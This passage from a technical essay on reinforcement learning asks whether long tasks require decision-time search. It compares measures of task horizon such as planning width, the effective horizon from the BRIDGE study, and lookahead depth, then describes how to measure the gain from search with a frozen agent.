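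The theorem bounds the data needed to learn a policy that acts by looking up its current state and time step in a table, so it doesn't answer the question about search. It doesn't bound computing time either, and the algorithm has to evaluate every policy in that enormous set. But it undermines one argument for search, that learning a good reactive policy for long episodes must take an impossibly large amount of data. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, also cite theoretical work suggesting that long horizons are not a fundamental barrier, and ask how to achieve the same with neural networks.

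### Dota 2 against Go and chess

OpenAI Five played very long episodes without an external planner. At each decision, it passed the current observation to a recurrent network, which carries memory between steps, and sampled an action from the output. It beat the reigning champions 2–0 and won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public.

Berner and colleagues give typical lengths of 80 moves for chess and 150 for Go. These figures appear to include both players' moves, so each player makes about half as many decisions. Each hero in a Dota 2 game makes more than a hundred times as many decisions as there are moves in a Go game, yet search makes Go programs much stronger.

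OpenAI Five's success, like DreamerV3's in Minecraft, does not show whether search would have helped. Berner and colleagues did not compare the system with a version that searched. Dota 2 is also harder to search than the board games. Most of the map is hidden, players must act every 0.13 seconds, and they have between 8,000 and 80,000 actions to choose from at a typical moment, compared with about 35 in chess and 250 in Go. OpenAI Five may therefore lack a planner because search would have required too much computation. The network may also have done some planning internally.

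Training made the task easier in other ways. OpenAI Five received extra rewards for events such as collecting resources, so it didn't have to learn everything from wins and losses. Hand-written scripts chose the order in which heroes bought items, and the system supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

To test how far ahead the agent could usefully learn, Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained with a discount horizon of 180 seconds (about 1,350 decisions) and continued training it with different discount factors. Longer horizons raised its win rate against the original agent, with diminishing returns, up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes (12 minutes is about 5,400 decisions). This is evidence that a policy without an external planner can learn from consequences thousands of decisions away.

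### How long horizons damage learning from fixed data

Reinforcement learning with neural networks often gets worse on longer tasks. Park and colleagues studied offline learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset without trying actions itself. Their four simulated robot tasks were arranging eight cubes, solving two button puzzles and walking a humanoid through a giant maze, with datasets of up to a billion transitions. None of the four standard methods they tried solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely on the cube task. Using networks of up to 591 million parameters didn't fix this.

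The same methods generally improved with more data when there were only two cubes or fewer buttons. This comparison can't isolate the effect of length, because removing objects also reduces the number of possible arrangements. Park and colleagues therefore built a simpler test called a combination lock, which has H states in a row and two actions. The correct action moves the agent forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The correct action for each state is chosen at random and then fixed, so the agent has to memorise all H. Park and colleagues varied H from 256 to 4,096.

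They trained two versions of DQN, which learns a Q-function by temporal-difference updates. The one-step version updates each state's estimate from the next state's estimate, so errors can spread backward from state to state. With 4,096 states, information about the goal needs about 4,096 such updates to reach the start. The 64-step version adds up the rewards over 64 steps and then uses the estimate for the state it reaches, which cuts the chain to about 64 updates.

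Both versions were trained to learn the same Q-function, each on data that covered its inputs evenly. As H grew, the one-step version's success rate fell faster. Both fitted their immediate training targets about equally well, but the one-step version's estimates were much further from the true values, and its errors increased with distance from the goal. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

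This is good evidence that length can make value functions harder to learn. It doesn't show that the lock needs search, because an agent that has memorised the correct actions can open it without looking ahead. As in the MNIST task, search gain could still rise with length because a planner made up for poor learning. Here, this might happen for the one-step version but not for the 64-step one.

Park and colleagues distinguish the value horizon from the policy horizon. The value horizon is the length of the chain of updates that carries information back from later rewards. The policy horizon is the distance to the goal for which the policy must directly choose an action. A method can shorten the policy horizon by using one policy to pick a nearby subgoal and another to choose actions to reach it.

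Their own method, SHARSA, shortens both horizons. The results below are average success rates after 1 million training steps on the largest dataset.

| Method | What it shortens | Eight cubes | Puzzle with 20 buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC+BC, a standard method | Neither | 0% | 19% |
| SAC+BC with multi-step updates | Value horizon | 0% | 20% |
| Hierarchical cloning | Policy horizon | 20% | 4% |
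| SHARSA | Both | 20% | 93% |

The two kinds of shortening helped on different tasks. With eight cubes, only the two-level methods succeeded, and most of their success came from one of the five test goals. In the button puzzle, neither kind worked well alone, but together they solved most goals. Multi-step updates alone made almost no difference in these two columns, although Park and colleagues report substantial gains from them on many tasks over the full 5 million steps. SHARSA was the only approach with non-trivial success on all four tasks, though it did not master all of them.

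### Choosing among 32 subgoals

At each step, SHARSA samples 32 possible subgoals, scores them with a learned Q-function and picks the best. Each subgoal is a state that the agent might reach 25 or 50 steps later, depending on the task. Comparing these states is a minimal form of decision-time search, but SHARSA doesn't build a tree or simulate how to reach a subgoal or what would follow. Park and colleagues describe the method as planning-free, so studies should list this kind of selection separately from both reactive policies and planners that use a model.

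Comparing SHARSA with hierarchical cloning gives some idea of how much choosing among subgoals adds. Hierarchical cloning trains the same two policies to imitate the data but takes one subgoal without scoring alternatives, as SHARSA would with a single candidate. In this comparison, choosing among 32 subgoals added nothing with eight cubes and 89 percentage points in the button puzzle. Both datasets consist of 1,000-step trajectories, so trajectory length can't explain the difference.

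Some of those 89 points come from SHARSA's value function, which hierarchical cloning lacks, rather than from search. A fairer comparison would be with a reactive policy trained to produce high-scoring subgoals directly. Park and colleagues tried two versions of this, and both did worse than sampling, especially in the puzzles. They suggest a reason unrelated to looking ahead: such training follows gradients, which may not be meaningful when a button is either on or off.

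### What shortening can lose

*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) gives small counterexamples where learning from short segments fails even with unlimited data. In one, the agent goes left or right at the start and then follows a long chain with no further choices. The reward comes only at the end of the chain, and only if the agent went left. If the learner sees only segments that leave out both the first action and the outcome, it cannot tell which action was better.

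In another example, a greedy action gives a reward of 1 at each step but leads to a large penalty after the segment ends. With 11 greedy steps and a penalty of 100, always acting greedily gives a total reward of −89, while always being patient gives 0. A learner that adds up only the rewards inside the segment still chooses the greedy action, as would a planner that looked only 11 steps ahead.

These examples apply to learners that use nothing beyond the segment. Park and colleagues' multi-step updates also add the estimated value of the state at the end of each segment, so a late penalty can still affect earlier estimates if the states record what the agent did. But the warning still partly applies to their methods because, as they acknowledge, SHARSA and similar methods implicitly assume that the behaviour in the data is nearly optimal within each short segment.

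Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, found that training on distant goals can lose information. They trained policies on goals at various distances, then tested them with a perfect planner that always supplied a subgoal a fixed, short distance away. Policies trained by imitation got much worse at reaching these subgoals when their training included more distant goals. Policies trained by reinforcement learning declined less.

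They attribute this to how much the goal reveals about the next action. If a robot has to move three objects, it can move them in up to six orders, all ending in the same arrangement. The final arrangement therefore gives little information about which object the robot picked up first, and a policy trained on such examples learns to rely less on its goal. Some training mixtures that included distant goals still worked well, so distance does not fully explain the result.

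Their design separates the distance to training goals, the distance to the subgoals given to the policy, and the length of the whole test. Search comparisons should separate these too.

### Turns and tokens

A language-model agent usually works in turns, writing some text, calling a tool and reading the result in each one. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) defines task length in its experiments as the number of turns multiplied by the number of steps per turn. By this measure, 100 one-step turns are as long as one 100-step turn, although they give the agent far more chances to read and respond. Measuring length in tokens also counts the agent's own reasoning, so a task appears longer when the agent is more verbose.

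The maximum number of turns is easy to report but may not reflect how many the task requires. In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained separate agents with limits from 10 to 80 turns. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated everyday apps, success rose from about 17% with a limit of 10 turns to about 60% with a limit of 30, then stayed roughly level up to a limit of 60. On a function-calling benchmark, results were similar for all limits between 20 and 50. Doubling the AppWorld limit from 30 to 60 therefore doesn't make the task twice as long in any way that affects success.

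Zhang and colleagues set the turn limit automatically, by taking the 90th percentile of turns in successful runs and adding 10. This limit is closer to what the task requires than an arbitrary maximum, but it still depends on the agent. The calculation also leaves out solutions that the current limit cuts off, which is one reason for the extra 10 turns.

### Human hours and METR's time horizon

Another approach is to measure how long a task takes a skilled person. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses this measure to summarise a model's ability as a 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model has a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

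Human time is useful because it doesn't depend on an agent's tokens, turns or speed. But it combines reading, typing, waiting and thinking, so an hour could consist of 300 routine edits or one difficult decision. These two tasks would count equally towards a model's time horizon, even if search helped only with the decision. The 50% time horizon describes a model's performance on a particular set of tasks, so it can't serve as the length of any one task.

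In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (May 2026) says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task set. That month it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours. For models this strong, the horizon is only a rough lower bound, so it is a poor variable to plot search gain against.

### How reliability lengthens the horizon

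Agents can complete longer tasks simply by making fewer mistakes. Suppose a task has t steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and any error ruins the run. The chance of finishing is pᵗ. Sinha and colleagues turn this into a formula for the length at which success falls to a chosen rate s:

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

For a success rate of s = 0.5, the length is about 69 steps at 99% per-step accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Cutting the error rate tenfold makes the horizon about ten times as long, even though the agent plans no better. A rising time horizon is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to search.

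Under this formula, requiring 80% success instead of 50% reduces the horizon to about a third, whatever the value of p. At 99% per-step accuracy, for example, it falls from 69 steps to 22.

These figures assume that the agent can't recover from errors. In the corridor, a wrong move adds only two steps, one to go left and one to come back. An agent that moves right 99% of the time will almost always cross 200 cells within 250 steps, but its chance under the formula is only 13%. The assumption is more realistic in Sokoban, where a single push can make the level unsolvable. Two tasks with the same number of steps can therefore require very different accuracy, so studies should report whether mistakes are reversible.

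### Long tasks with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues tested whether language models fail on long tasks even when the tasks require no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. On every turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The words given on each turn determined what the model had to do next, so the task could be thousands of steps long without requiring any lookahead.

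Models that answered without writing out their reasoning still failed quickly. Nearly all of them got the first step right almost every time, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, fell below 50% success within 15 turns. Larger models lasted longer. Since the models were given the plan and the facts, this improvement can't have come from better planning or more knowledge.

The error rate also rose during the task, but the formula assumes constant accuracy. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Some models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1 even with an error-free history, so length alone caused part of the decline. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did. Very large models mostly overcame the effect of length, but still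 did worse after seeing their own mistakes.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every previous answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to pursue the correct answer instead of continuing the pattern in their context. They also suggest that it may have helped that the models couldn't see their reasoning from earlier turns. Removing earlier history also helped models that didn't reason, which supports the second explanation.

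Reasoning made an even larger difference when the model had to do many steps in one turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, models including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed at most six. Among the reasoning models, which date from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 steps, Grok 4 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176.

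The models that spent more computation before answering completed much longer tasks, but this doesn't show that long tasks need search, because this task offers no alternative plans to compare. Written reasoning can help simply by letting a model work through the sum in stages. On other tasks, the same reasoning might include a search through alternatives, so switching reasoning on and off doesn't isolate the value of search. Sampling several answers in parallel and taking a majority vote, which uses extra computation without a longer chain of reasoning, brought only marginal improvements.

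## Measuring horizon by the depth of the solution

An experimenter can double a task's time limit without changing its solution, so the limit is a poor measure of horizon. Measures of solution depth avoid this problem because they depend on what a successful agent has to do. The simplest such measure is the number of moves in the shortest plan. The most demanding is how far ahead a particular trained agent must look, because calculating it requires that agent's value function as well as the rules of the task.

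### Counting moves and real choices

Computing the solution length requires only the rules of the task and a test for success, not an agent. Breadth-first search examines every state one move from the start, then every state two moves away, and so on. It finds the exact length if there are few enough states to store. For larger tasks, the length of any successful run is an upper bound.

Solution length also counts moves that involve no decision. In Nidadala and Guthi's left-or-right example, only the first move is a choice, but the solution length is 1,000 if 999 forced steps follow it. A stricter count includes only real choices, which are steps on the solution path where at least one available action would lower the best return still possible. This count requires the optimal value of every action, which dynamic programming can compute for a small task by working backward from the end. If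 an experimenter pads the 8-step puzzle to 200 steps, it still has eight real choices.

The number of real choices depends heavily on how the task is scored. If the 200-step corridor has a limit of exactly 200 steps, a single move to the left loses the reward, so all 200 steps are real choices. With a limit of 250 and no discounting, the agent can make 25 wrong moves and still get the full reward. No single mistake on the shortest path matters, so the number of real choices drops to zero, even though the same rule works in both versions.

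### Branching factor and planning width

The branching factor is the number of actions available at each step. With b actions, there are bᵈ sequences of d moves, so the work of searching them all grows quickly with depth. But many sequences can lead to the same state. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) enumerates the states that an agent can reach in the first 50 decisions of Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road. Its three actions allow about 7 × 10²³ sequences, which lead to only about 34,000 distinct states. A planner that recognises repeated states can therefore do far less work than one that tries all bᵈ sequences.

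Planning width, which Lipovetzky and Geffner introduced in 2012, measures how many facts about a state a planner must track together. *General Policies, Serializations, and Planning Width* (Bonet and Geffner, 2020) describes each state by its atoms, simple facts such as "block A is on the table". IW(1) is a breadth-first search that discards a state unless it makes some atom true for the first time in the search. IW(k) does the same with combinations of up to k atoms.

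The width of a problem is the smallest k for which a suitable chain of combinations, each with at most k atoms, leads from the start to the goal. A chain is suitable if every shortest plan for one combination can be extended by a single action to a shortest plan for the next, and every shortest plan for the last combination is also a shortest plan for the whole problem. If the width is at most k, IW(k) always finds a shortest plan and expands at most Nᵏ states, where N is the number of atoms. This bound grows exponentially with the width but not with the length of the plan.

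Clearing a block that has 50 others stacked on it takes at least 100 actions, because the agent must lift each of the 50 and put it on the table, but the problem's width is 1. Lipovetzky and Geffner took the problems used in planning competitions up to 2012 and split them into 37,921 instances with one goal each. IW(2) solved more than 88% of these instances, including every instance in 26 of the 37 domains.

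The corridor also has width 1, because each step to the right puts the agent in a new cell. Suppose the puzzle's atoms record each move made and whether the puzzle is solved. The last combination before the solution must specify all seven earlier moves, so the width is 7. Width therefore ranks these two tasks correctly without a value function.

A general policy solves every instance of a family of problems. Bonet and Geffner show that if a family has an optimal general policy based on features that its encoding represents, its width is bounded, meaning that it doesn't grow with the size of the problem. Unbounded width is therefore evidence against a simple optimal rule in terms of those features. Low width shows that search takes little computation, but not that a trained agent has learned such a rule. In *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (2026),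 a width-limited search uses little computation to find states the agent can reach, and a learned policy chooses among them.

Width has the drawback of depending on how the task is encoded. When the task is to move packages one by one into the next room, the width grows with the number of packages if each has a name, but is 2 if the packages are interchangeable and the encoding includes a suitable counter. Problems with several joint goals often have no bounded width, according to *Sketch Decompositions for Classical Planning via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

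Measuring width doesn't require a written description of the actions. The formulation in *Is Policy Learning Overrated?* (2021), which applies width-based planning to Atari, allows a black-box simulator. But width can be too coarse to be useful. *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* (2023) cites a class of video games in which IW(1) explored too few states and IW(2) too many. Running IW(k) with increasing k gives only a lower bound on the width, because it may find a plan longer than the shortest one before k reaches the true width.

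### The effective planning window

Malik, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning In Continuous State Spaces*, propose a measure for games that an agent can lose by reacting too late. Their effective planning window is a number of steps, C, such that if the agent hasn't lost yet, it could still have won from its position C steps ago. In Pong, the agent may already be too far from the ball to reach it, but the game continues until the ball crosses the line. C is at most the number of steps the ball takes to cross the screen, however many rounds the game lasts. Malik and colleagues estimate that C is at most 15 in games of at least 200 steps, based on how many steps the paddle takes to travel along its side.

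The number of training episodes their algorithm needs grows in proportion to A^(2C+2), where A is the number of actions, rather than exponentially with the episode length. But for six actions and C = 15, A^(2C+2) is still about 8 × 10²⁴. C helps explain why a longer game of Pong isn't necessarily much harder, but the bound can't be used to estimate how much training the game takes.

Malik and colleagues' analysis assumes that every episode is either optimal or ends early in failure. Laidlaw and colleagues found that this doesn't really hold in any of their benchmark tasks, and they use a different window, W. It is the smallest number of steps for which an agent always plays optimally by choosing the sequence of actions with the highest total reward over the next W steps and ignoring everything later. Computing W requires a complete table of the task's transitions and rewards.

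W was 25 in versions of Pong that stopped after 50, 70 and 100 decisions, so doubling the episode length had no effect on it. In Freeway, W rose from 44 at 50 decisions to 150 at 200.

### Lookahead depth and the value of later states

W is the lookahead depth for an agent that gives no value to anything beyond the end of its search. A better estimate of those later rewards can make a shorter search sufficient. Let Q¹(s, a) be the agent's initial estimate for taking action a in state s. Each extra step of lookahead produces a new estimate:

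Qⁱ⁺¹(s, a) = R(s, a) + max over a′ of Qⁱ(s′, a′)

where R is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. (This leaves out discounting.) The lookahead depth is the smallest k for which the action with the highest Qᵏ is optimal. For W, Q¹ is just the immediate reward. If Q¹ is the exact optimal value, the lookahead depth is 1, and the agent doesn't even need a simulator because its Q-values already compare the actions.

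Looking further ahead can also make decisions worse. In Samiei and colleagues' fork, the left path gives a reward of 10, and the right path gives rewards of 0, 50 and −50 in turn, so left is better without discounting. An agent that ignores everything beyond its search chooses left with one step of lookahead, right with two, and left again with three. The smallest depth that works is 1, but searching to depth 2 leads to the wrong choice. It is therefore safer to report the smallest depth at which that search and all deeper ones choose correctly, which is 3 here.

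### The GORP algorithm and the effective horizon

Laidlaw and colleagues define Q¹ as the average return from taking an action and then acting completely at random. They call a task k-QVI-solvable if k steps of lookahead with these values are enough to act optimally in every state. (QVI stands for Q-value iteration, the update that produces Qⁱ⁺¹ from Qⁱ.) In a 1-QVI-solvable task, the action with the highest average return when followed by random play is always the best action.

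They designed an algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy, or GORP, to learn in such tasks. It has two settings: k, the number of steps to examine exhaustively, and m, the number of random trials for each sequence. For a deterministic task with T steps and a fixed start, it works as follows:

1. List all Aᵏ sequences of k actions.
2. For each sequence, play m episodes that start with it and continue at random until the end.
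3. Average the rewards from those m episodes.
4. Find the sequence with the highest average and keep only its first action.
5. Replay the actions kept so far, and repeat the procedure from the state they reach until all T actions have been chosen.

GORP goes through T rounds, and each round takes Aᵏm episodes of T steps. The total number of steps is therefore

T²Aᵏm = T²Aᴴ, where H = k + log_A(m)

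The logarithm converts random trials into equivalent steps of lookahead, because multiplying m by A adds as much computation as increasing k by 1. For each k, Laidlaw and colleagues take the smallest m that lets GORP find an optimal policy with probability at least one half. The effective horizon is the smallest resulting H over all k.

Suppose A = 3, k = 1 and m = 729. Since 729 = 3⁶, H = 1 + 6 = 7. If T = 50, GORP needs 50² × 3⁷ samples, or about 5.5 million. Trying half of all possible 50-step sequences would take about 1.8 × 10²⁵ samples.

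The number 729 comes from a small empty room in MiniGrid, a collection of grid-world tasks. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward, and it has 100 steps to reach a goal square. Wherever the goal is still reachable, random play gets there with a probability of at least about 1 in 729. For tasks with a single reward for reaching a goal, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

H ≤ 1 + log_A(ln(2T)/p)

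where p is that minimum probability. This gives 8.52 for the room, but a more careful calculation shows that H is below 1.64. The corresponding sample counts are about 116 million and 61,000. A study that reports H should therefore state how it calculated the value and whether it is only an upper bound.

The same theorem shows that every such goal task is 1-QVI-solvable. This includes the puzzle, because the exact random-play values are positive only for correct moves. But an agent that knew those values would already have the solution, and estimating them takes tens of thousands of random trials. A difficult task can therefore look trivial when judged by k alone.

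### Sparse, dense and delayed rewards

The number of trials needed depends on how clearly random play reveals the better action. For a k-QVI-solvable task with no negative rewards, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

H_k ≤ k + max log_A(QᵏV*/Δ²) + log_A(6 ln(2TAᵏ))

Here H_k is the value of H for a particular k, V* is the best possible return from a state, and Δ is the gap in Qᵏ between the best action and the next best. The maximum is over actions and the states that an optimal policy visits. A smaller gap requires more trials to detect.

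They apply this to three tasks in which only one sequence of T actions is fully correct.

With sparse rewards, the agent receives 1 for completing the whole sequence and nothing otherwise. After a correct first action, random play finishes the sequence with probability 1/A^(T−1). Q¹ and Δ both equal this probability, so QV*/Δ² is A^(T−1), and H is close to T.

**Dense rewards.** The agent receives 1 for each correct action until its first mistake. A correct first action is worth at least 1, even if the agent then plays randomly, and a wrong one is worth 0. The bound on H is 1 + log_A(T), ignoring constants and smaller terms, but the true value is 1. A single trial of each action always identifies the correct one, so k = 1 and m = 1 are enough.

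**Delayed rewards.** The agent earns the same rewards as in the dense task but receives them all at the end. GORP plays every trial to the end and adds up the rewards, so the delay doesn't change any comparison it makes, and H is still 1.

Delaying the rewards, however, increases W from 1 to T, because a planner that ignores everything after its window finds no reward until the window reaches the end. Delay therefore makes the task much deeper for that planner but no harder for GORP, which uses the full return directly. The sparse task is difficult because random play almost never distinguishes a good first action from a bad one. Delay can still harm other learners, such as the one-step DQN that Park and colleagues tested.

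### Testing the measures on 155 tasks

To test whether H predicts how deep reinforcement learning performs, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a dataset of 155 deterministic tasks: 67 from Atari games, 55 from Procgen (a set of games with randomly generated levels) and 33 from MiniGrid. They enumerated every reachable state in each task, up to tens of millions of states, to compute the measures or bounds on them. Enumerating the states limited episodes to between 10 and 200 decisions. In most of the Atari tasks, the agent makes only two decisions per second, so even 200 decisions cover less than two minutes of play.

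They trained PPO on each task for up to 5 million steps and checked whether it found an optimal policy. The table compares these results with whether choosing the action with the highest value under random play is optimal.

| Is greedy play on random-policy values optimal? | PPO succeeded | PPO failed |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

About two-thirds of the tasks had this property. PPO solved 77% of them and 29% of the rest. When PPO solved a task without the property, a few steps of lookahead on the random policy's values were also enough to solve it.

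They also tested a second algorithm, DQN, and compared the number of samples each algorithm needed with several theoretical bounds. The rank correlations below include, for each algorithm, only the tasks it solved.

| Bound on samples | What it uses | Correlation for PPO | Correlation for DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| T⌈Aᵀ/2⌉ | Episode length and number of actions | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| T²Aᵂ | Planning window | 0.69 | 0.58 |
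| T²Aᴴ | Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 |

PPO's sample needs had a correlation of 0.77 with DQN's, so H predicted each algorithm's results about as well as the other algorithm's results did. H's predictions were also closer in absolute terms than the planning window's. For PPO, the bound based on H was typically off by a factor of about 31, compared with about 110,000 for the bound based on the planning window. The discount horizon could not have ranked most of these tasks, because Laidlaw and colleagues used γ = 1 for all the Atari and Procgen games.

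These results are good evidence that episode length is a poor measure of how hard a task is to learn. But the 155 tasks are not fully independent, since Breakout and Freeway each appear at eight different lengths. H was also not the better measure in every test. When the researchers added intermediate rewards to the MiniGrid tasks, H predicted the change in how many samples PPO needed better than W did (correlations of 0.48 and 0.20), but W was the better predictor for DQN (0.70 and 0.35).

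Across versions of the same game, the measures don't always rise together. When Laidlaw and colleagues extended Freeway from 70 to 100 decisions, their upper bound on H rose from 9.1 to 55.4, but at 200 decisions it fell to 30.3.

H also overestimates difficulty when an agent can reuse a skill. In Pong limited to 30 decisions, GORP took more than 80 million steps to find an optimal policy, while PPO and DQN each took fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that the neural networks learned to hit the ball once and reused that skill in later rounds, whereas GORP learns each time step separately.

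### Adding randomness

GORP produces a fixed list of actions, which fails if the same action can have different results. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) therefore used random versions of the BRIDGE tasks, in which the environment had a 25% chance at each step of repeating the agent's previous action. In more than half the tasks, acting greedily on the random policy's values still achieved at least 95% of the best possible return.

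Their stochastic effective horizon replaces the number of trials with the gap between actions:

H̄_k = k + log_A(1/Δ_k²)

where Δ_k is the smallest gap in Qᵏ between the best action and the next best in any state, with total rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. As before, the stochastic effective horizon is the smallest value over all k. In deterministic tasks, it is an upper bound on H, apart from logarithmic terms.

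They also replaced GORP with an algorithm called SQIRL. GORP averages many trials from the same state, which may never occur twice in a random environment. SQIRL instead trains a neural network on random play to predict the return from each state and action, then trains it on k − 1 rounds of the lookahead update. The resulting policy chooses each action from the current state without searching.

| Algorithm | Random tasks solved, out of 155 |
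|---|---|
| PPO | 96 |
| DQN | 76 |
| SQIRL | 69 |
| GORP | 26 |

SQIRL solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of the tasks that both failed to solve. Laidlaw and colleagues capped k at 5 and tuned k and m separately for each task, so SQIRL is more useful for explaining results than as a practical algorithm. Its success shows that training can do a few steps of lookahead in advance and store the results in a reactive policy.

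### Why hard-to-learn tasks may not need search

The effective horizon, H, measures how much experience an agent needs to learn a task. A task with a large H does not necessarily need search when the agent acts, as the combination lock that Park and colleagues used shows. Suppose the lock has 4,096 states and two actions, and an episode lasts 4,096 steps. One wrong action loses the reward, so H is close to the full episode length. But if the combination never changes, a trained agent can store it in 4,096 bits, or 512 bytes, and gains nothing from search.

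Conversely, search can make a large difference even when H is as small as possible. Suppose the 8-step puzzle gives a reward of 1 for every correct move until the first mistake. Each layout then has H = 1, for the same reason as the dense-reward task. If the layouts are new and a reactive policy can't work them out, it earns about a third of one reward on average. With a simulator, the same agent can test all four actions at each step and earn all eight rewards using 32 simulated moves.

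BRIDGE can't show whether H predicts search gain on fresh instances. Procgen was designed to test agents on unfamiliar levels, but BRIDGE treats each level as a separate task and trains agents on it directly. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that an agent in a deterministic task can just learn a fixed sequence of actions. Such a sequence isn't enough in the random versions, but the agent is still trained and tested on the same level.

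The following table compares the measures on the corridor and the original puzzle. The corridor has a limit of 200 steps, and each puzzle layout is new.

| Measure | What is needed to compute it | Corridor | Puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution length | Rules and a test for success | 200 | 8 |
| Real choices | Optimal value of every action | 200 | 8 |
| Branching factor | List of available actions | 2 | 4 |
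| Planning width | Simulator and a list of atoms | 1 | 7 |
| Planning window, W | All transitions and rewards | 200 | 8 |
| Effective horizon, H | All transitions and rewards, and an exploration policy | About 200 | About 8 |
| Lookahead depth with the agent's own values | Optimal actions, a simulator and the trained value function | 1 | 8 |

Researchers can compute all of these measures before training except lookahead depth with the agent's own values, which is the only one that accounts for what the agent has learned. H can reflect prior knowledge to some extent, because GORP can use a pre-trained policy in place of random play. Laidlaw and colleagues tried this on 82 tasks, using policies trained on human play or other Procgen levels, and H predicted how starting from these policies changed the number of samples PPO needed. But H still measures how much more training the agent needs on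 that task.

To measure lookahead depth for a trained agent, researchers can collect states that it reaches on fresh instances and use an exact solver to find the best actions in each state. They then search from each state to increasing depths, starting at one step, and use the agent's own value function at the end of each search. For each state, they record the smallest depth at which search chooses a best action and continues to do so at every greater depth they tried. If the reactive policy already chooses a best action, they should record the depth as 0, because search can't improve that decision even if the value function is poor. Researchers can calculate these depths before they measure search gain, because they don't need to run full episodes with search. The depths are specific to the trained network, and a larger network or more training might reduce them.

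Studies should report the distribution of these depths, because a single unusual state can determine the maximum. An agent that needs eight steps of lookahead in one state out of 10,000 has much less to gain from search than one that needs three steps in half of its states. Laidlaw and colleagues had a similar problem with their general bound on H, which was often far too high because of states with tiny gaps that GORP almost never reached.

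## Measuring how much search adds when a trained agent acts

Lookahead depth can suggest where search should help a trained agent, but only an experiment can show how much it does help. The quantity to measure, search gain, can be written as

gain(B, D) = score when the agent searches with B simulations to depth D − score of its policy alone

A simulation is one imagined path through possible futures. Search gain varies with B and D, so a single point on its curve can be misleading.

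### The procedure

1. Train the agent once and freeze its weights.
2. Run the policy without search on a set of fresh instances.
3. Run the same weights on the same instances with search, raising the number of simulations until the score levels off or falls.
4. Fix the number of simulations and vary the maximum depth.
5. Plot the scores, with the policy's score as the baseline and a confidence interval for each difference.

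Using the same instances throughout lets researchers compare results layout by layout, so a few hard layouts don't distort the difference. The agent should also pick its final action the same way in every run. If it samples from the policy's probabilities when search is off but takes the top-ranked action when search is on, some of the gain may come from acting less randomly.

*Learning-Guided Planning in Large Dynamic Action Spaces* (2026) shows why one budget isn't enough. The task is to choose stops for a mobile charger that can recharge several sensors at once. At each decision, the search considers 32 candidates out of about 1,125. With a budget of 32 simulated steps, or about one per candidate, search improved the score by 0.0008, with a confidence interval from −0.0072 to 0.0084. With 128 steps, the improvement was 0.0128, with an interval from 0.0024 to 0.0216. An experimenter who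 tried only the smaller budget would have concluded that search added nothing. (The comparison covers only ten scenarios.)

### How tree search uses a policy and a value function

MuZero's tree search starts at the current state. Each simulation moves down the tree by repeatedly choosing the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c × π(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average return that earlier simulations found after taking action a in state s, rescaled to between 0 and 1. π(s, a) is the probability the policy assigns to action a in state s. N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have tried that action, and N(s) is the total for all actions in that state. The factor c is about 1.25 for small searches and grows slowly with the number of simulations.

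The first term favours actions that have done well so far. The second favours actions that the policy likes and the search has rarely tried. Suppose nine simulations have passed through a state with two actions:

- The policy gives the first action a probability of 0.8. Eight simulations have tried it, with an average return of 0.5.
- The policy gives the second action a probability of 0.2. One simulation has tried it, with a return of 0.6.

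The formula gives 0.83 for the first action and 0.98 for the second, so the tenth simulation tries the second.

When a simulation reaches an action that the search hasn't tried from that state, it adds the resulting state to the tree and stops. The value function estimates the return from there, and the search uses this estimate to update the averages along the path. After the last simulation, the agent chooses its action according to how often the search tried each one. A short search tends to repeat the policy's preference. In the example, the first action would still lead by eight tries to two after ten simulations, although the second looks better.

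The policy largely determines which futures the search examines, and the value function scores the states where the search stops. Errors in either can make search useless or harmful, even on a task that requires looking ahead.

### Searching to learn and searching to act

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the ways in which MuZero benefits from search. They used eight tasks:

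- Ms. Pacman and Hero, two Atari games
- Minipacman, a simplified Pacman with randomly generated mazes
- Sokoban
- Go on a 9x9 board, against a program of strong amateur standard
- three simulated control tasks, in which the agent swings a double pendulum upright (Acrobot), makes a cheetah run, or makes a humanoid stand up

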